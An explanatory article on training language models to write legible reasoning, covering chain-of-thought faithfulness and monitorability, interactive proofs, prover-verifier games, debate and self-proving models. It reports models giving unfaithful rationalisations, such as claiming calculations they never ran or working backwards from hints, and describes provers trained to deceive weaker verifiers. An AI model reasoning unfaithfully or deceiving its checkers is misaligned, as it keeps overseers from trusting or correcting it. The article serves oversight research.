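# Training AI models to reason legibly: prover-verifier games, language rewards and the accuracy cost

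## Why a correct answer can come with reasoning nobody can check

Legibility training is a group of methods for getting large language models to write reasoning that a person or a weaker model can follow and check. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer a question, and developers train this reasoning mostly by checking the final answer. This has made models far better at mathematics and programming, but it does not directly reward clear reasoning, so the reasoning can become hard to read. Researchers have tried several remedies, including games in which a strong model has to convince a weak one, and extra rewards for reasoning that stays in one language or agrees with the answer.

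### The chain of thought and the outcome reward

The intermediate text is called the model's chain of thought, reasoning or trace. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) defined it as "a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps" leading to a final answer, and found that large models write such steps when the prompt contains a few worked examples. The steps help the model as well as the reader. Nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, which passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that the result of a late layer can reach an earlier layer only through the tokens already written. The written text therefore serves as the model's memory when a problem has many dependent steps.

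Later models learned to do this through training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long internal chain of thought before it replies. In this kind of training, the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

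An outcome reward is a score that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short example in code. One function searches the output for a boxed number or a line beginning "final answer", and another returns 1 if the result matches the stored solution and 0 if it does not. The rest of the output does not affect this score. The same code adds a small bonus for format, but the model earns part of it if the word "Step" or "Therefore" appears anywhere in its output, which is a poor test of clarity.

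*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that wrote 16 attempts at every question during training. Each attempt received an "advantage", which was its own reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of each correct attempt as a whole, including its reasoning, and lowers the probability of each wrong one. A correct attempt gets the same +1.73 whether it is written in tidy sentences or half-finished fragments.

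When training R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags. It deliberately left the reasoning otherwise unconstrained because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might hold the model back. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Korbak and colleagues point out that the only pressure such a reward puts on the reasoning is to help reach a correct answer. The reasoning stays readable mostly because the model first learned from human writing, so it starts out using words roughly as people do. Further training can make the reasoning less readable. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that people became worse at judging a model's solutions to school mathematics after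 the model was trained for correctness alone.

Models can reach correct answers and still reason legibly. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, gave five reasoning models hard problems and had one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade the chains of thought behind the correct answers. The models' average legibility scores ranged from about 97% to nearly 100%. To check whether the grader favoured its own writing, they repeated the grading with Gemini 2.5 Flash, also one of the five, and got similar results. But both graders were strong models, which may follow reasoning that a person couldn't. The scores also don't isolate the effect of an outcome reward, because at least one of the graded models, DeepSeek-R1, had also been rewarded for keeping to one language.

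### One sum and four properties

Take the sum 36 + 59. An answer of 95 is correct, and an outcome reward checks nothing else.

With reasoning added, the answer might read "6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9; the answer is 95." This reasoning is legible. Legibility is how easily a given reader, human or model, can follow a piece of reasoning and spot its errors. Wrong reasoning can also be legible. "6 + 9 = 15, write 5; 3 + 5 = 8; the answer is 85" is just as legible, because anyone who learned column addition will quickly find the missing carry. Emmons and colleagues use the word more narrowly, calling a chain of thought legible if a human can read and follow it, even if it is confused or has little to do with the answer. Kirchner and colleagues also require that the reader understand the text well enough to notice any error. The narrower sense is easier to measure, but a high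 score on it is weaker evidence that a reader would catch a mistake.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 internally. One path estimated the rough size of the total while a separate path worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1. That explanation is legible and leads to the correct answer, but it is unfaithful, a rationalisation that doesn't describe how the model produced the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do sums "in its head" without any such guide. Claude gave this explanation after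 answering, so it wasn't strictly a chain of thought, but a chain of thought can be unfaithful in the same way.

Reasoning can also be faithful but illegible. Suppose a model cannot do a sum in one go, and writes "K7 v5" before it answers 95. During training, it has learned to use "K7" for "somewhere in the nineties" and "v5" for "ends in a five". If a researcher deletes the two marks, the model gets the sum wrong. The model therefore relies on the marks, and they faithfully record its reasoning, but a reader cannot tell them from noise. If the model had answered 85, nobody could have found the faulty mark. Emmons and colleagues allow for something like this by grading "coverage", whether the text contains all the necessary steps, separately from legibility. A chain of thought in a language the user cannot read can score the maximum for coverage and zero for legibility.

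Outcome rewards do not reliably prevent either failure. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle. After training, the model's final answer depended less on its written reasoning on 19 of them, and on 17 a second model that read the reasoning was less able to work out the answer from it.

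Monitorability, the last of the four properties, is how well an observer can detect a specified behaviour by reading the reasoning. Suppose the prompt includes an answer key containing 95, and a teacher wants to know whether the model copied it. The teacher can tell if the chain of thought reads "the key has 95, so 95", but not if it gives the carrying explanation. That explanation would be ideal for a teacher looking only for slips in arithmetic, so the monitorability of a text depends on which behaviour the observer is trying to detect.

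Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, add that the observer must also beat a simple baseline on new cases. In one of their tests, they planted hints from an authority in factual questions, and a monitor correctly separated the answers that had changed from those that had not. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the test gave no evidence that the reasoning had helped.

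Whether a model's written reasoning is a rationalisation depends partly on how hard the task is. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) distinguishes two roles for that reasoning. In "CoT-as-rationalization", the model has already settled on its answer, so the text may not give the true reason. The sum 36 + 59 is easy enough for this to happen. In "CoT-as-computation", the model cannot solve the problem in a single pass through its layers, so it has to write out the necessary steps. Even on a hard task, though, a model can fail to do the work and still write something plausible. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but Anthropic could find no trace of it inside the model. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that would lead to it.

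OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, increasingly solve even hard tasks without writing the steps out in detail, according to OpenAI research that the Russian business publication Инк reported on in November 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the written sequence.

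### Legible to whom

Whether a solution is legible depends on who is reading it. If someone works out 36 + 59 by writing "36 + 60 − 1 = 95", most adults can check it at a glance, but a child who knows only column addition may not see where the 60 came from. Strong models can leave the same kind of gap for weak ones. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) warn that a reasoning trace may be coherent from line to line and still skip steps that only a strong model can fill in. This matters because plans for supervising very capable models often rely on weaker models, or on people, to read those models' reasoning.

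Researchers measure legibility for different readers, so their results are hard to compare. Kirchner and colleagues gave their human judges 45 seconds per solution, so they measured legibility under time pressure. Emmons and colleagues take the reader to be the user who asked the question, with that user's language and expertise. They give a zero to a chain of thought written entirely in Chinese if the question was in English, even if a Chinese speaker would find it clear.

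A reader can also miss a mistake through lack of competence, even with all the information needed to find it. In another experiment, Li and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models grade analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. The jury had all the information it needed: the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On one model's analyses, it picked the right grade 42% of the time, while grading every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. In one case, all three jurors accepted a claim that stray null characters would make a program overrun its memory. The claim was false, because the functions in question all stop at the same null character, and two human experts rejected it. Across the whole set, the two humans agreed with each other moderately well, but the jury agreed only slightly with either of them.

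### Private reasoning and the solution on the screen

A reasoning model usually writes two texts, a chain of thought and then a reply to the user. DeepSeek's template put the chain of thought in "think" tags and the reply in "answer" tags. Training can target either one. For the finished R1, *DeepSeek-R1* describes a helpfulness reward that scored only the reply, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The language reward applied to the chain of thought, and the harmlessness reward applied to both texts.

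*Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model meant to help students with science and mathematics questions, needed a separate reward for the presented solution. When trained with a reward for accuracy alone, the model often finished its reasoning, gave the correct answer and stopped without explaining it to the student. The developers added a reward that grew with the length of the final answer and with how well that length was balanced against the length of the reasoning. This measure is crude because it counts characters, and a long explanation can still be a bad one.

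What users see may be even further from the model's actual reasoning. Several commercial models release only a summary of the chain of thought, so Roytburg and colleagues left them out of their comparison. Li and colleagues note that a summary can drop the hesitations and corrections a monitor would want to see, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The same model writes the chain of thought and the final output, and Korbak and colleagues warn that training the output to please may change the chain of thought as well.

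In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, the chain of thought was also the solution that the judges read. Their trained model solved fewer problems than one trained for correctness alone, a loss they call a legibility tax. They suspect that they overestimated this loss, because a model could reason in any form and a second model, a translator, could then make the result readable. The first of two questions about these methods is how much accuracy models lose when trained to be legible, and whether a translator can prevent that loss.

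A legible solution doesn't have to show how the model reasoned if the reader only wants to check the answer. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as a means of verifying a solution while "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it", where the prover is the model that offers the solution. For example, a reader can confirm that 36 + 59 is 95 by checking each line of Claude's explanation, which describes carrying the 1, even though Claude didn't add the numbers that way. But to find out whether the model took the number from an answer key, the reader also needs the explanation to be faithful to how the model got it.

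## Interactive proofs and the first prover-verifier game

Someone can check an answer without trusting whoever produced it. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems need, makes this idea precise. A powerful prover claims that something is true, and a verifier with much less computing power decides whether to accept the claim. The verifier is trustworthy, but the prover may lie. Prover-verifier games take their set-up and much of their vocabulary from this theory.

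### One written proof

In the simplest case, the prover gives the verifier a written proof to check. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a verifier can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. Finding the proof may take far longer than checking it.

*E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (Babai, 1990) illustrates this with a fable. King Arthur has 150 knights, 150 ladies and a chart of which pairs like each other, and he orders the magician Merlin to marry everyone to someone they like. Merlin sees at once that this is impossible. His first proof goes through every possible way of pairing them off and marks a mismatched couple in each. The proof is correct, but the number of pairings has 263 digits, so Arthur could never finish reading it. Merlin then finds 79 knights who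 between them like only 78 ladies, so at least one of those knights must go without a match. Arthur can quickly check this second proof against the chart.

Arthur next wants to seat the knights at a round table so that each gets on with both neighbours. If such a seating exists, Merlin can give the seating plan as a short proof. If none exists, nobody knows a general way to give a short proof of that, and complexity theorists conjecture that there isn't one.

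### Letting the verifier ask questions

In 1985, Babai and, independently, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff proposed a way around this limit. Both papers let the verifier toss coins, question the prover and accept a very small risk of error. Babai and Moran (1988) argue that this is closer to what mathematicians do, since a proof is "a process of convincing a distrustful party" and not just a sequence of symbols.

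Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, require an interactive proof to have two properties:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, a prover that follows the rules convinces the verifier with very high probability.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier except with very small probability, whatever it does.

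For a problem of length n, the chance of error must fall below 1/n, 1/n² and every higher power of 1/n as n grows. Completeness requires only that one good prover exists, but soundness must hold against every possible prover. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, soundness therefore requires no assumptions about the prover, provided the verifier's coin tosses are random.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991) give an example that uses graphs in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. The prover can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by writing down the relabelling. Nobody knew a comparable short proof that two graphs are *not* isomorphic, but the researchers found an interactive one.

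Take two graphs on the points A, B, C and D. The "path" has the lines A–B, B–C and C–D, and the "star" has A–B, A–C and A–D. Each has three lines, but no relabelling turns one into the other, because the star has a point that touches all three lines and the path doesn't. The prover claims that the graphs are not isomorphic, and the verifier tests the claim in rounds:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin and picks the path for heads or the star for tails.
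2. It shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover. After tails, for example, it might send C–A, C–B and C–D.
3. The prover replies "path" or "star".
4. The verifier rejects the claim if the reply doesn't match the coin.

An honest prover sees that C touches three lines and replies "star". It can do this in every round, so the verifier always accepts the true claim, a property called completeness.

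Now suppose the prover falsely claims that the path A–B–C–D is not isomorphic to the path B–D–A–C. There are 12 different ways to label a path of four points, and shuffling either graph produces each of the 12 equally often. The graph the prover receives therefore contains no information about the coin, so even a prover with unlimited computing power answers correctly with probability 1/2. The verifier tosses a new coin each round, so a cheating prover passes 10 rounds with probability 1/1,024 and 20 rounds with probability 1/1,048,576.

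Anyone can tell these small graphs apart without help. When graphs have thousands of points, the verifier may have no practical way to tell them apart, but it can still easily toss coins and shuffle labels. The verifier never learns how the prover recognised the graphs.

This protocol fails if the prover can see the coin, because it could then report the result. Babai's version of interactive proofs makes the coins public, but Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that it can still prove the same things as the private-coin version by using other protocols. The verifier does need coins, because if its questions were predictable, the prover could write out the entire conversation in advance as a written proof. Goldreich and colleagues note that interactive proofs without coin tosses cover exactly the problems in NP.

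### How much interaction adds

For several years, researchers thought that interaction added little to NP, but three results within a month at the end of 1989 changed this view. On 27 November, Noam Nisan announced an interactive proof that used several provers to establish the value of a permanent, a number computed from a square grid of numbers. The permanent resembles the determinant but is far harder to calculate. On 13 December, Nisan, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow and Howard Karloff announced a version with one prover, and on 26 December Adi Shamir extended the method.

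The one-prover version forces a prover that lies once to keep lying. Merlin states the permanent of an n-by-n grid. By definition, this is a weighted sum of the permanents of n smaller grids, so Merlin must state those as well. If the total was false, at least one of the smaller values is false too. Arthur doesn't know which, so he merges the smaller grids two at a time.

To merge grids A and B, Arthur considers all the grids (1 − t)A + tB, where t is a number. The permanent of such a grid is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, and Merlin has to state this polynomial. It must match the value he gave for A at t = 0 and the value he gave for B at t = 1, so if either value was false, the polynomial is false. A false polynomial can agree with the true one for at most n values of t. Arthur picks t at random from N numbers, so Merlin's value for the merged grid is also false, except with probability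 at most n/N.

Arthur repeats this until only a one-by-one grid is left, a single number he can read for himself. According to Babai, the chance that a lie goes undetected is less than n³/N. For a 10-by-10 grid and a billion possible values of t, this is less than one in a million.

*IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) proved that interactive proofs cover exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class, PSPACE, contains every problem in NP, as well as the task of showing that King Arthur's seating plan is impossible. Complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP but haven't proved it.

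### A game in which both players learn

In all these proofs, mathematicians designed the verifier's questions by hand and then proved that they work. No such design is known for most tasks given to neural networks. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed using training to find one. Their prover and verifier are both neural networks, and the verifier has to learn what counts as good evidence while the prover learns to supply it.

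In each round, both networks see a yes-or-no problem, the prover sends one message, and the verifier gives a probability that the answer is "yes". The verifier's goal is to be correct. The prover's goal is to get a "yes", whether or not that is correct. Training adjusts each network to reduce a penalty, called its loss:

- the verifier's loss is −log(probability it gives to the correct answer);
- the prover's loss is −log(probability the verifier gives to "yes").

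Suppose the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 90%. With logarithms to base 2, the prover's loss is 0.15 whichever answer is correct. If "yes" is correct, the verifier's loss is also 0.15, and raising the probability of "yes" lowers both losses. If "no" is correct, the verifier's loss is 3.32. The game therefore rewards the prover for helping the verifier when the claim is true and for deceiving it when the claim is false.

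The verifier must also be too weak to solve the problem alone, or it would not need the prover's messages. Anil and colleagues suggest making the verifier's network smaller, or choosing problems where finding a solution takes a large search but checking one is easy.

The researchers' two aims for the trained verifier correspond to completeness, meaning that some prover can get every true claim accepted, and soundness, meaning that no prover can get a false one accepted. The prover sends a single message and the verifier sends no queries, so the game is closer to a written proof than to the graph example. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, therefore place it at the level of NP, below protocols with more rounds or more provers.

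### Why the order of play matters

Whether the game leads to honest proofs depends on which player chooses its strategy first. A strategy here is a general rule for handling every problem, stored in a network's weights. "Verifier first" means the verifier fixes its rule and the prover then adapts to it, even though the prover still sends the message.

Anil and colleagues show why this matters with a game in which the prover can send the message 0, 1 or 2. The problem is a single bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the prover always argues that it is 1. The verifier sees only the message. The prover can be honest and send the bit itself, or be vague and send 2 every time. The verifier can say "yes" only to the message 1, always say "no", always say "yes", or mix these rules.

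Suppose the verifier's probabilities stay between 1% and 99%, because complete certainty would make some losses infinite. The prover's average loss is then as follows.

| Who commits first | Prover's loss if honest | Prover's loss if vague | Prover's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover | 3.33 | 1.00 | Vague |
| Verifier | 3.33 | 6.64 | Honest |

When the prover commits first, the verifier adapts to its strategy. If the prover is honest, the verifier learns to read its messages and assigns "yes" a probability of 99% when the bit is 1 and 1% when the bit is 0. Because the loss is logarithmic, the prover's loss is very large in the second case. Its average loss is lower if it sends uninformative messages, since the verifier can then do no better than 50%. The prover therefore does this, and the verifier is right only half the time. The researchers call this "flood-the-zone", after the political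 tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can't tell what is true.

When the verifier commits first, it can adopt the rule of giving 99% to "yes" after the message 1 and 1% after any other message. A vague prover then gets 1% every time, while an honest one gets 99% half the time, so honesty is now the prover's best response. The verifier can predict this and has no better rule to commit to.

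This outcome is a verifier-leading equilibrium, also called a Stackelberg equilibrium because games with a leader and a follower are known as Stackelberg games. The verifier chooses the best rule given how the prover will respond, and the prover responds as well as it can to that rule.

If both players choose at the same time, the natural stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. An honest prover and a verifier that believes only the message 1 form such an equilibrium. But so do a vague prover that always sends 2 and a verifier that always answers 50%. Both players can get stuck in this second equilibrium, because the prover gains nothing by sending clearer messages to a verifier that ignores them, and the verifier gains nothing by using messages that are always the same.

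Anil and colleagues also varied when the players learn which problem they face, giving eight versions of the game. In four of them, the verifier sees the problem before it chooses a rule, so it can ignore the prover and adopt "always yes" or "always no" to suit that problem. In a fifth, the prover commits first and sends uninformative messages. Complete and sound proofs are equilibria of the other three: the version in which both players choose at once and then see the problem, and the two in which the verifier commits before anyone sees it. Only the two verifier-first versions also rule out bad equilibria.

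The proof for the verifier-first versions assumes that some rule available to the verifier is both complete and sound. If the verifier commits to that rule, the prover's best response is to send correct proofs of true claims, and the verifier's loss is zero. If the verifier gives any weight to a rule that isn't complete, there is a true claim that no prover can get that rule to accept. If it gives any weight to a rule that isn't sound, there is a false claim that some prover can get that rule to accept. Either way, the verifier's loss is above zero, so its choice is not an equilibrium because it would do better by switching to the complete and sound rule.

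The assumption is strong because the rule must never make a mistake, while ordinary interactive proofs allow a small chance of error. Hammond and Adam-Day found that the theorem fails once this condition is relaxed. They constructed a problem that has a valid protocol in the usual probabilistic sense, but for which a verifier-leading equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid protocol. Kirchner and colleagues later adapted the original theorem to solutions written by language models.

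### Two toy experiments

Finding a verifier-leading equilibrium directly takes a lot of computation, because each change to the verifier requires working out how the prover would respond. Anil and colleagues instead updated the two networks in turn, a way of looking for a Nash equilibrium, and then tested whether the result was also a verifier-leading equilibrium. They had some reason to expect this to work, because they proved that in a slightly larger version of the three-message game, ordinary gradient descent reaches the honest outcome when both players learn at once, as long as the verifier learns much faster. When the prover leads, gradient descent ends with a prover that sends only meaningless messages.

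The verifier could have reached high accuracy during training without learning to check proofs, by picking up a "tell", an accidental difference between the messages that the prover sends for true claims and for false ones. The researchers therefore stopped training the verifier and attacked it in two ways. They trained the prover further against it, and they used a powerful optimiser to adjust the messages directly to make the verifier output "yes". For comparison, they attacked a second verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover, which always argued for the correct answer.

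The first experiment used the bit-guessing game with 16 possible messages. The prover could not send "1" when the bit was 0, or "0" when the bit was 1, but it could send any of the other 14 messages at any time. After about 400 training steps, the verifier had learned to say "yes" only to the message "1". It accepted every true claim and rejected every false one under both attacks. The verifier from cooperative training also accepted every true claim, but the attacks made it accept every false one too.

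The second experiment, FindThePlus, was a visual search task. Each image was a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares containing one 3-by-3 plus sign, and the verifier had to identify the colour of the plus. It could view only part of the image, so it relied on the prover's message to choose which part. The prover always argued for the same colour, say blue. Its message was a list of 32 numbers, whose meaning the two networks learned during training.

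The prover and verifier settled on a sensible protocol. The prover sent the location of the blue plus if the image contained one, and otherwise the location of the patch that looked most like one. The verifier looked there, accepted the claim if it found a blue plus, and rejected it if not. Under attack, the verifier still accepted every true claim. It rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and 99% of those backed by directly optimised messages. The verifier from cooperative training again rejected none of the false claims.

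The paper's results list these rejection rates as "precision", but the captions also call them "specificity", the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, which fits the numbers. The cooperative verifier scored zero although it accepted every true claim, so its score can't be precision, the share of accepted claims that are true.

The near-perfect scores also partly reflect how the researchers chose which results to report. In the bit-guessing game, they kept training until the verifier withstood the attacks perfectly. In FindThePlus, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, so they reported the point where it best resisted the optimised messages, from the best of four runs. The experiments show that training can find a robust protocol, but not how often it will. Cooperative training failed more clearly. The prover never had a reason to deceive the verifier, so the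 verifier never learned to resist deception.

### From every prover to the attacks that training found

In the graph example, soundness holds against any possible prover because the message contains no information about the coin. For the FindThePlus verifier, the evidence of soundness is that two searches mostly failed to find messages that fooled it. One trained the prover for 500 more steps, and the other optimised the message for at most 300 steps. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier may accept false proofs that are hard to find, and a stronger prover might find them.

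Cryptographers also use a weaker form of soundness. Goldreich and colleagues describe "arguments", which are sound only against provers that run in polynomial time, so cheating is infeasible but not impossible. An argument still comes with a proof of soundness against every such prover, though the proof often assumes that some well-studied problem, such as factoring large numbers, is hard. A trained verifier has no such proof for any class of provers.

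Repeating the test doesn't help much either. In the graph example, a cheating prover faces a new coin toss every round, so its chance of fooling the verifier halves each time. But a trained network that wrongly accepts a message will normally accept it again, because its weights haven't changed and it sends the prover no random questions.

Training also usually minimises the verifier's average loss, while soundness has to hold for every problem. Hammond and Adam-Day give the example of a verifier that checks whether code meets its specification. A verifier trained to minimise average loss may be right about most new programs even though a prover can still fool it with some incorrect ones. To prevent this, training would have to minimise the worst-case loss, which is the verifier's chance of error on the program it is most likely to misjudge. That is harder because a finite training set may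 not include that program.

The theorems also describe exact equilibria, which real training only approximates. Anil and colleagues warn that a system could behave unexpectedly if people use it before training reaches an equilibrium.

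## Other protocols: more rounds, more provers, or a fixed verifier

In the 2021 game, the prover sends one message and the verifier must decide without asking questions. Later researchers let the verifier ask questions, added a second prover, or replaced the learned verifier with a fixed algorithm or a strong model that grades proofs. These changes affect how far a user can trust an accepted answer and how much someone has to know before training starts.

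### Letting a learned verifier ask questions

Hammond and Adam-Day describe all such games in one framework, in which a protocol sets who can message whom and in what order. As in the 2021 game, the verifier is too weak to solve the problem alone, and the provers' goals sometimes conflict with its own. In their running example, the verifier has to decide whether a strong model's program matches a plain-language description. Formal checking tools can't check this because nobody has a practical way to turn the description into a formal specification.

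The theorem for the single-message game fails if the verifier can make mistakes. In Hammond and Adam-Day's counterexample, the problem is a number from 0 to 3, and the prover claims that it is odd. The verifier always accepts the message 1, accepts 2 with probability 5/8, accepts 0 with probability 3/8 and never accepts 3. An honest prover sends 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. The verifier then accepts every true claim, and no strategy available to the prover gets a false claim accepted more than 5/8 of the time. This is a valid proof system in the usual probabilistic sense, because the two error rates add up to less than 1. But these strategies aren't an equilibrium, because when the number is 2, the prover can raise its chance of acceptance from 3/8 to 5/8 by sending 2 instead of 0.

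Hammond and Adam-Day also argue the converse, that an equilibrium may not be a valid proof system, but their printed example doesn't establish this. In it, the prover sends 3 for the number 3, although it is also permitted a strategy that differs only in sending 1 for that number, and the verifier always accepts 1.

Their own protocol lets the prover and verifier take turns and scores both on the worst case, so the verifier can't neglect rare problems. Let C be the verifier's highest chance of rejecting a true claim, and S its highest chance of accepting a false one:

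- the verifier's loss is C + S;
- the prover's loss is C − S.

They prove that if a valid proof system exists, the valid systems are exactly the approximate verifier-leading equilibria of this game. The game can also handle every problem in PSPACE, not just those in NP. They suggest adding an adversary during training that picks the true claim and the false claim on which the verifier does worst. Their experiments used simpler training methods, so the theorem doesn't cover the networks they trained.

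Another version has two provers, which can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the questions start. The verifier can question them separately and compare their answers. In theory, this extends the game to problems in NEXP, whose written proofs can be exponentially long.

Another version is zero-knowledge, meaning the verifier learns the answer and nothing else. To test this, a second weak network tries to imitate the conversation without contacting the prover. If its imitations are statistically close to real conversations, the verifier gained nothing that it couldn't have made up. Zero-knowledge protocols could stop someone from copying a model by questioning it. They also show that checking a claim can be very different from understanding it, since a zero-knowledge proof convinces the reader without teaching them why the claim is true.

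### Where interaction helped

Hammond and Adam-Day first tested the protocols on pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 points each. The verifier had to decide whether the graphs were isomorphic. Its network had two graph-processing layers, compared with five in the prover's, so the verifier could not tell some pairs apart by itself.

The verifier became almost perfect when it could ask the prover several rounds of questions. It can pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. If the prover can find one, the graphs are probably isomorphic. The single-message game, debate and the two-prover game did not help. The researchers attribute this mainly to the task, because a verifier that can't send messages can't use this method, and learning is harder for a verifier with two provers. Interaction helped most when the verifier was too small to solve the task alone.

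The second test used 4,877 programming problems, each with a correct solution and a copy containing a subtle bug. The median bug changed only seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. Over eight rounds, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the conversations in which it had earned a reward.

Every protocol modestly improved on a verifier trained alone. The multi-round and two-prover games gained the most accuracy, around 11%. The researchers ran each test case ten times and counted the cases in which the verifier was wrong every time. The two-prover game did best on this measure. But the measure covers only the provers the verifier trained with, so it doesn't establish soundness.

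Part of the gain may also come from a poorly trained baseline. The lone verifier initially rejected too many programs, and training on its own correct verdicts made this worse. Replacing some of its verdicts with the true answers during training raised its average accuracy considerably. The same change barely affected the average accuracy of the interactive protocols, though it reduced the number of cases they always got wrong. The evidence that interaction prevents persistent errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raises average accuracy.

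### Debate

In a debate, two provers argue for opposite answers in front of the same judge, and each gains by pointing out the other's errors, which helps the judge. In some other games, the judge sees only one prover at a time. In the Merlin-Arthur classifier, for example, the verifier receives a single piece of evidence from either a helpful or an unhelpful prover and isn't told which. It has to detect any deception by itself, though it may answer "not sure".

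On the programming task, debate initially did worse than the multi-round game because the verifier rejected too many programs. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest this happened because the prover arguing for rejection only has to claim that one line contains a bug, while its opponent has to defend every line. When they corrected the training bias, debate improved and did particularly well at avoiding persistent errors.

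An opponent's criticism can also be wrong. In one debate from before training, the provers discussed a program that had to keep an average between 3 and 5 when its input was 4. The prover arguing for rejection listed ten values as evidence that the average might drift out of range. Those values average 4.4, which is within range, so the example supported the program. The verifier still rejected the program, though the program may have been faulty for some other reason.

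Two other studies from 2024 compared debate with "consultancy", in which one prover argues its case to the judge. As Hammond and Adam-Day summarise them, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy but was only slightly better than a judge working alone. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael found that training the provers made judges more accurate in debate but not in consultancy.

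### A fixed verifier

All these learned verifiers may have weaknesses that nobody has found. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) avoids this risk by training only the prover. A person writes the verifier as an ordinary algorithm and proves that it is sound on every input. The paper calls a model "Self-Proving" if it usually gives a correct answer and convinces this verifier.

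Their example is the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest whole number that divides two others. Suppose a model answers that the GCD of 212 and 159 is 53. As proof, it sends two whole numbers, 1 and −1. The verifier makes two checks:

1. It multiplies and adds: 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53, which matches the answer.
2. It confirms that 53 divides both 212 and 159.

By Bézout's identity, any answer that passes both checks is the GCD. The answer 51 fails because it doesn't divide 212. The answer 1 divides both numbers, but it has no valid proof because adding multiples of 212 and 159 always gives a multiple of 53.

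Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In Transcript Learning, the model imitates proofs that the verifier has already accepted. This requires a supply of such proofs, for example from a known algorithm. The verifier also accepts exact copies of these proofs, so the rate at which the model produces exact copies is a lower bound on its success rate, and training raises this bound.

The other method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, needs no example proofs. The model writes its own answer and proof, and training makes that output more likely only if the verifier accepts it. On average, these updates point in the direction that increases the acceptance rate fastest. Training has nothing to reinforce unless the verifier already accepts some of the model's proofs, so the researchers first train the model with Transcript Learning.

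They tested both methods on a small model with 6.3 million parameters, using pairs of numbers up to 10,000.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model lost about one percentage point of accuracy when it learned to prove its answers. After plain Transcript Learning, it gave a correct answer without a valid proof on well over a third of the inputs, so a rejected proof doesn't mean the answer is wrong. Training with verifier feedback helped but took more than a month on a single GPU.

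The best model learned to write some steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find a GCD, before its proof. These steps helped the model as a chain of thought would, but they didn't have to be legible because a simple program removed them before the verifier saw the proof. The model also proved answers for some pairs of numbers that needed more steps than its training examples had shown, so it wasn't only copying out the algorithm.

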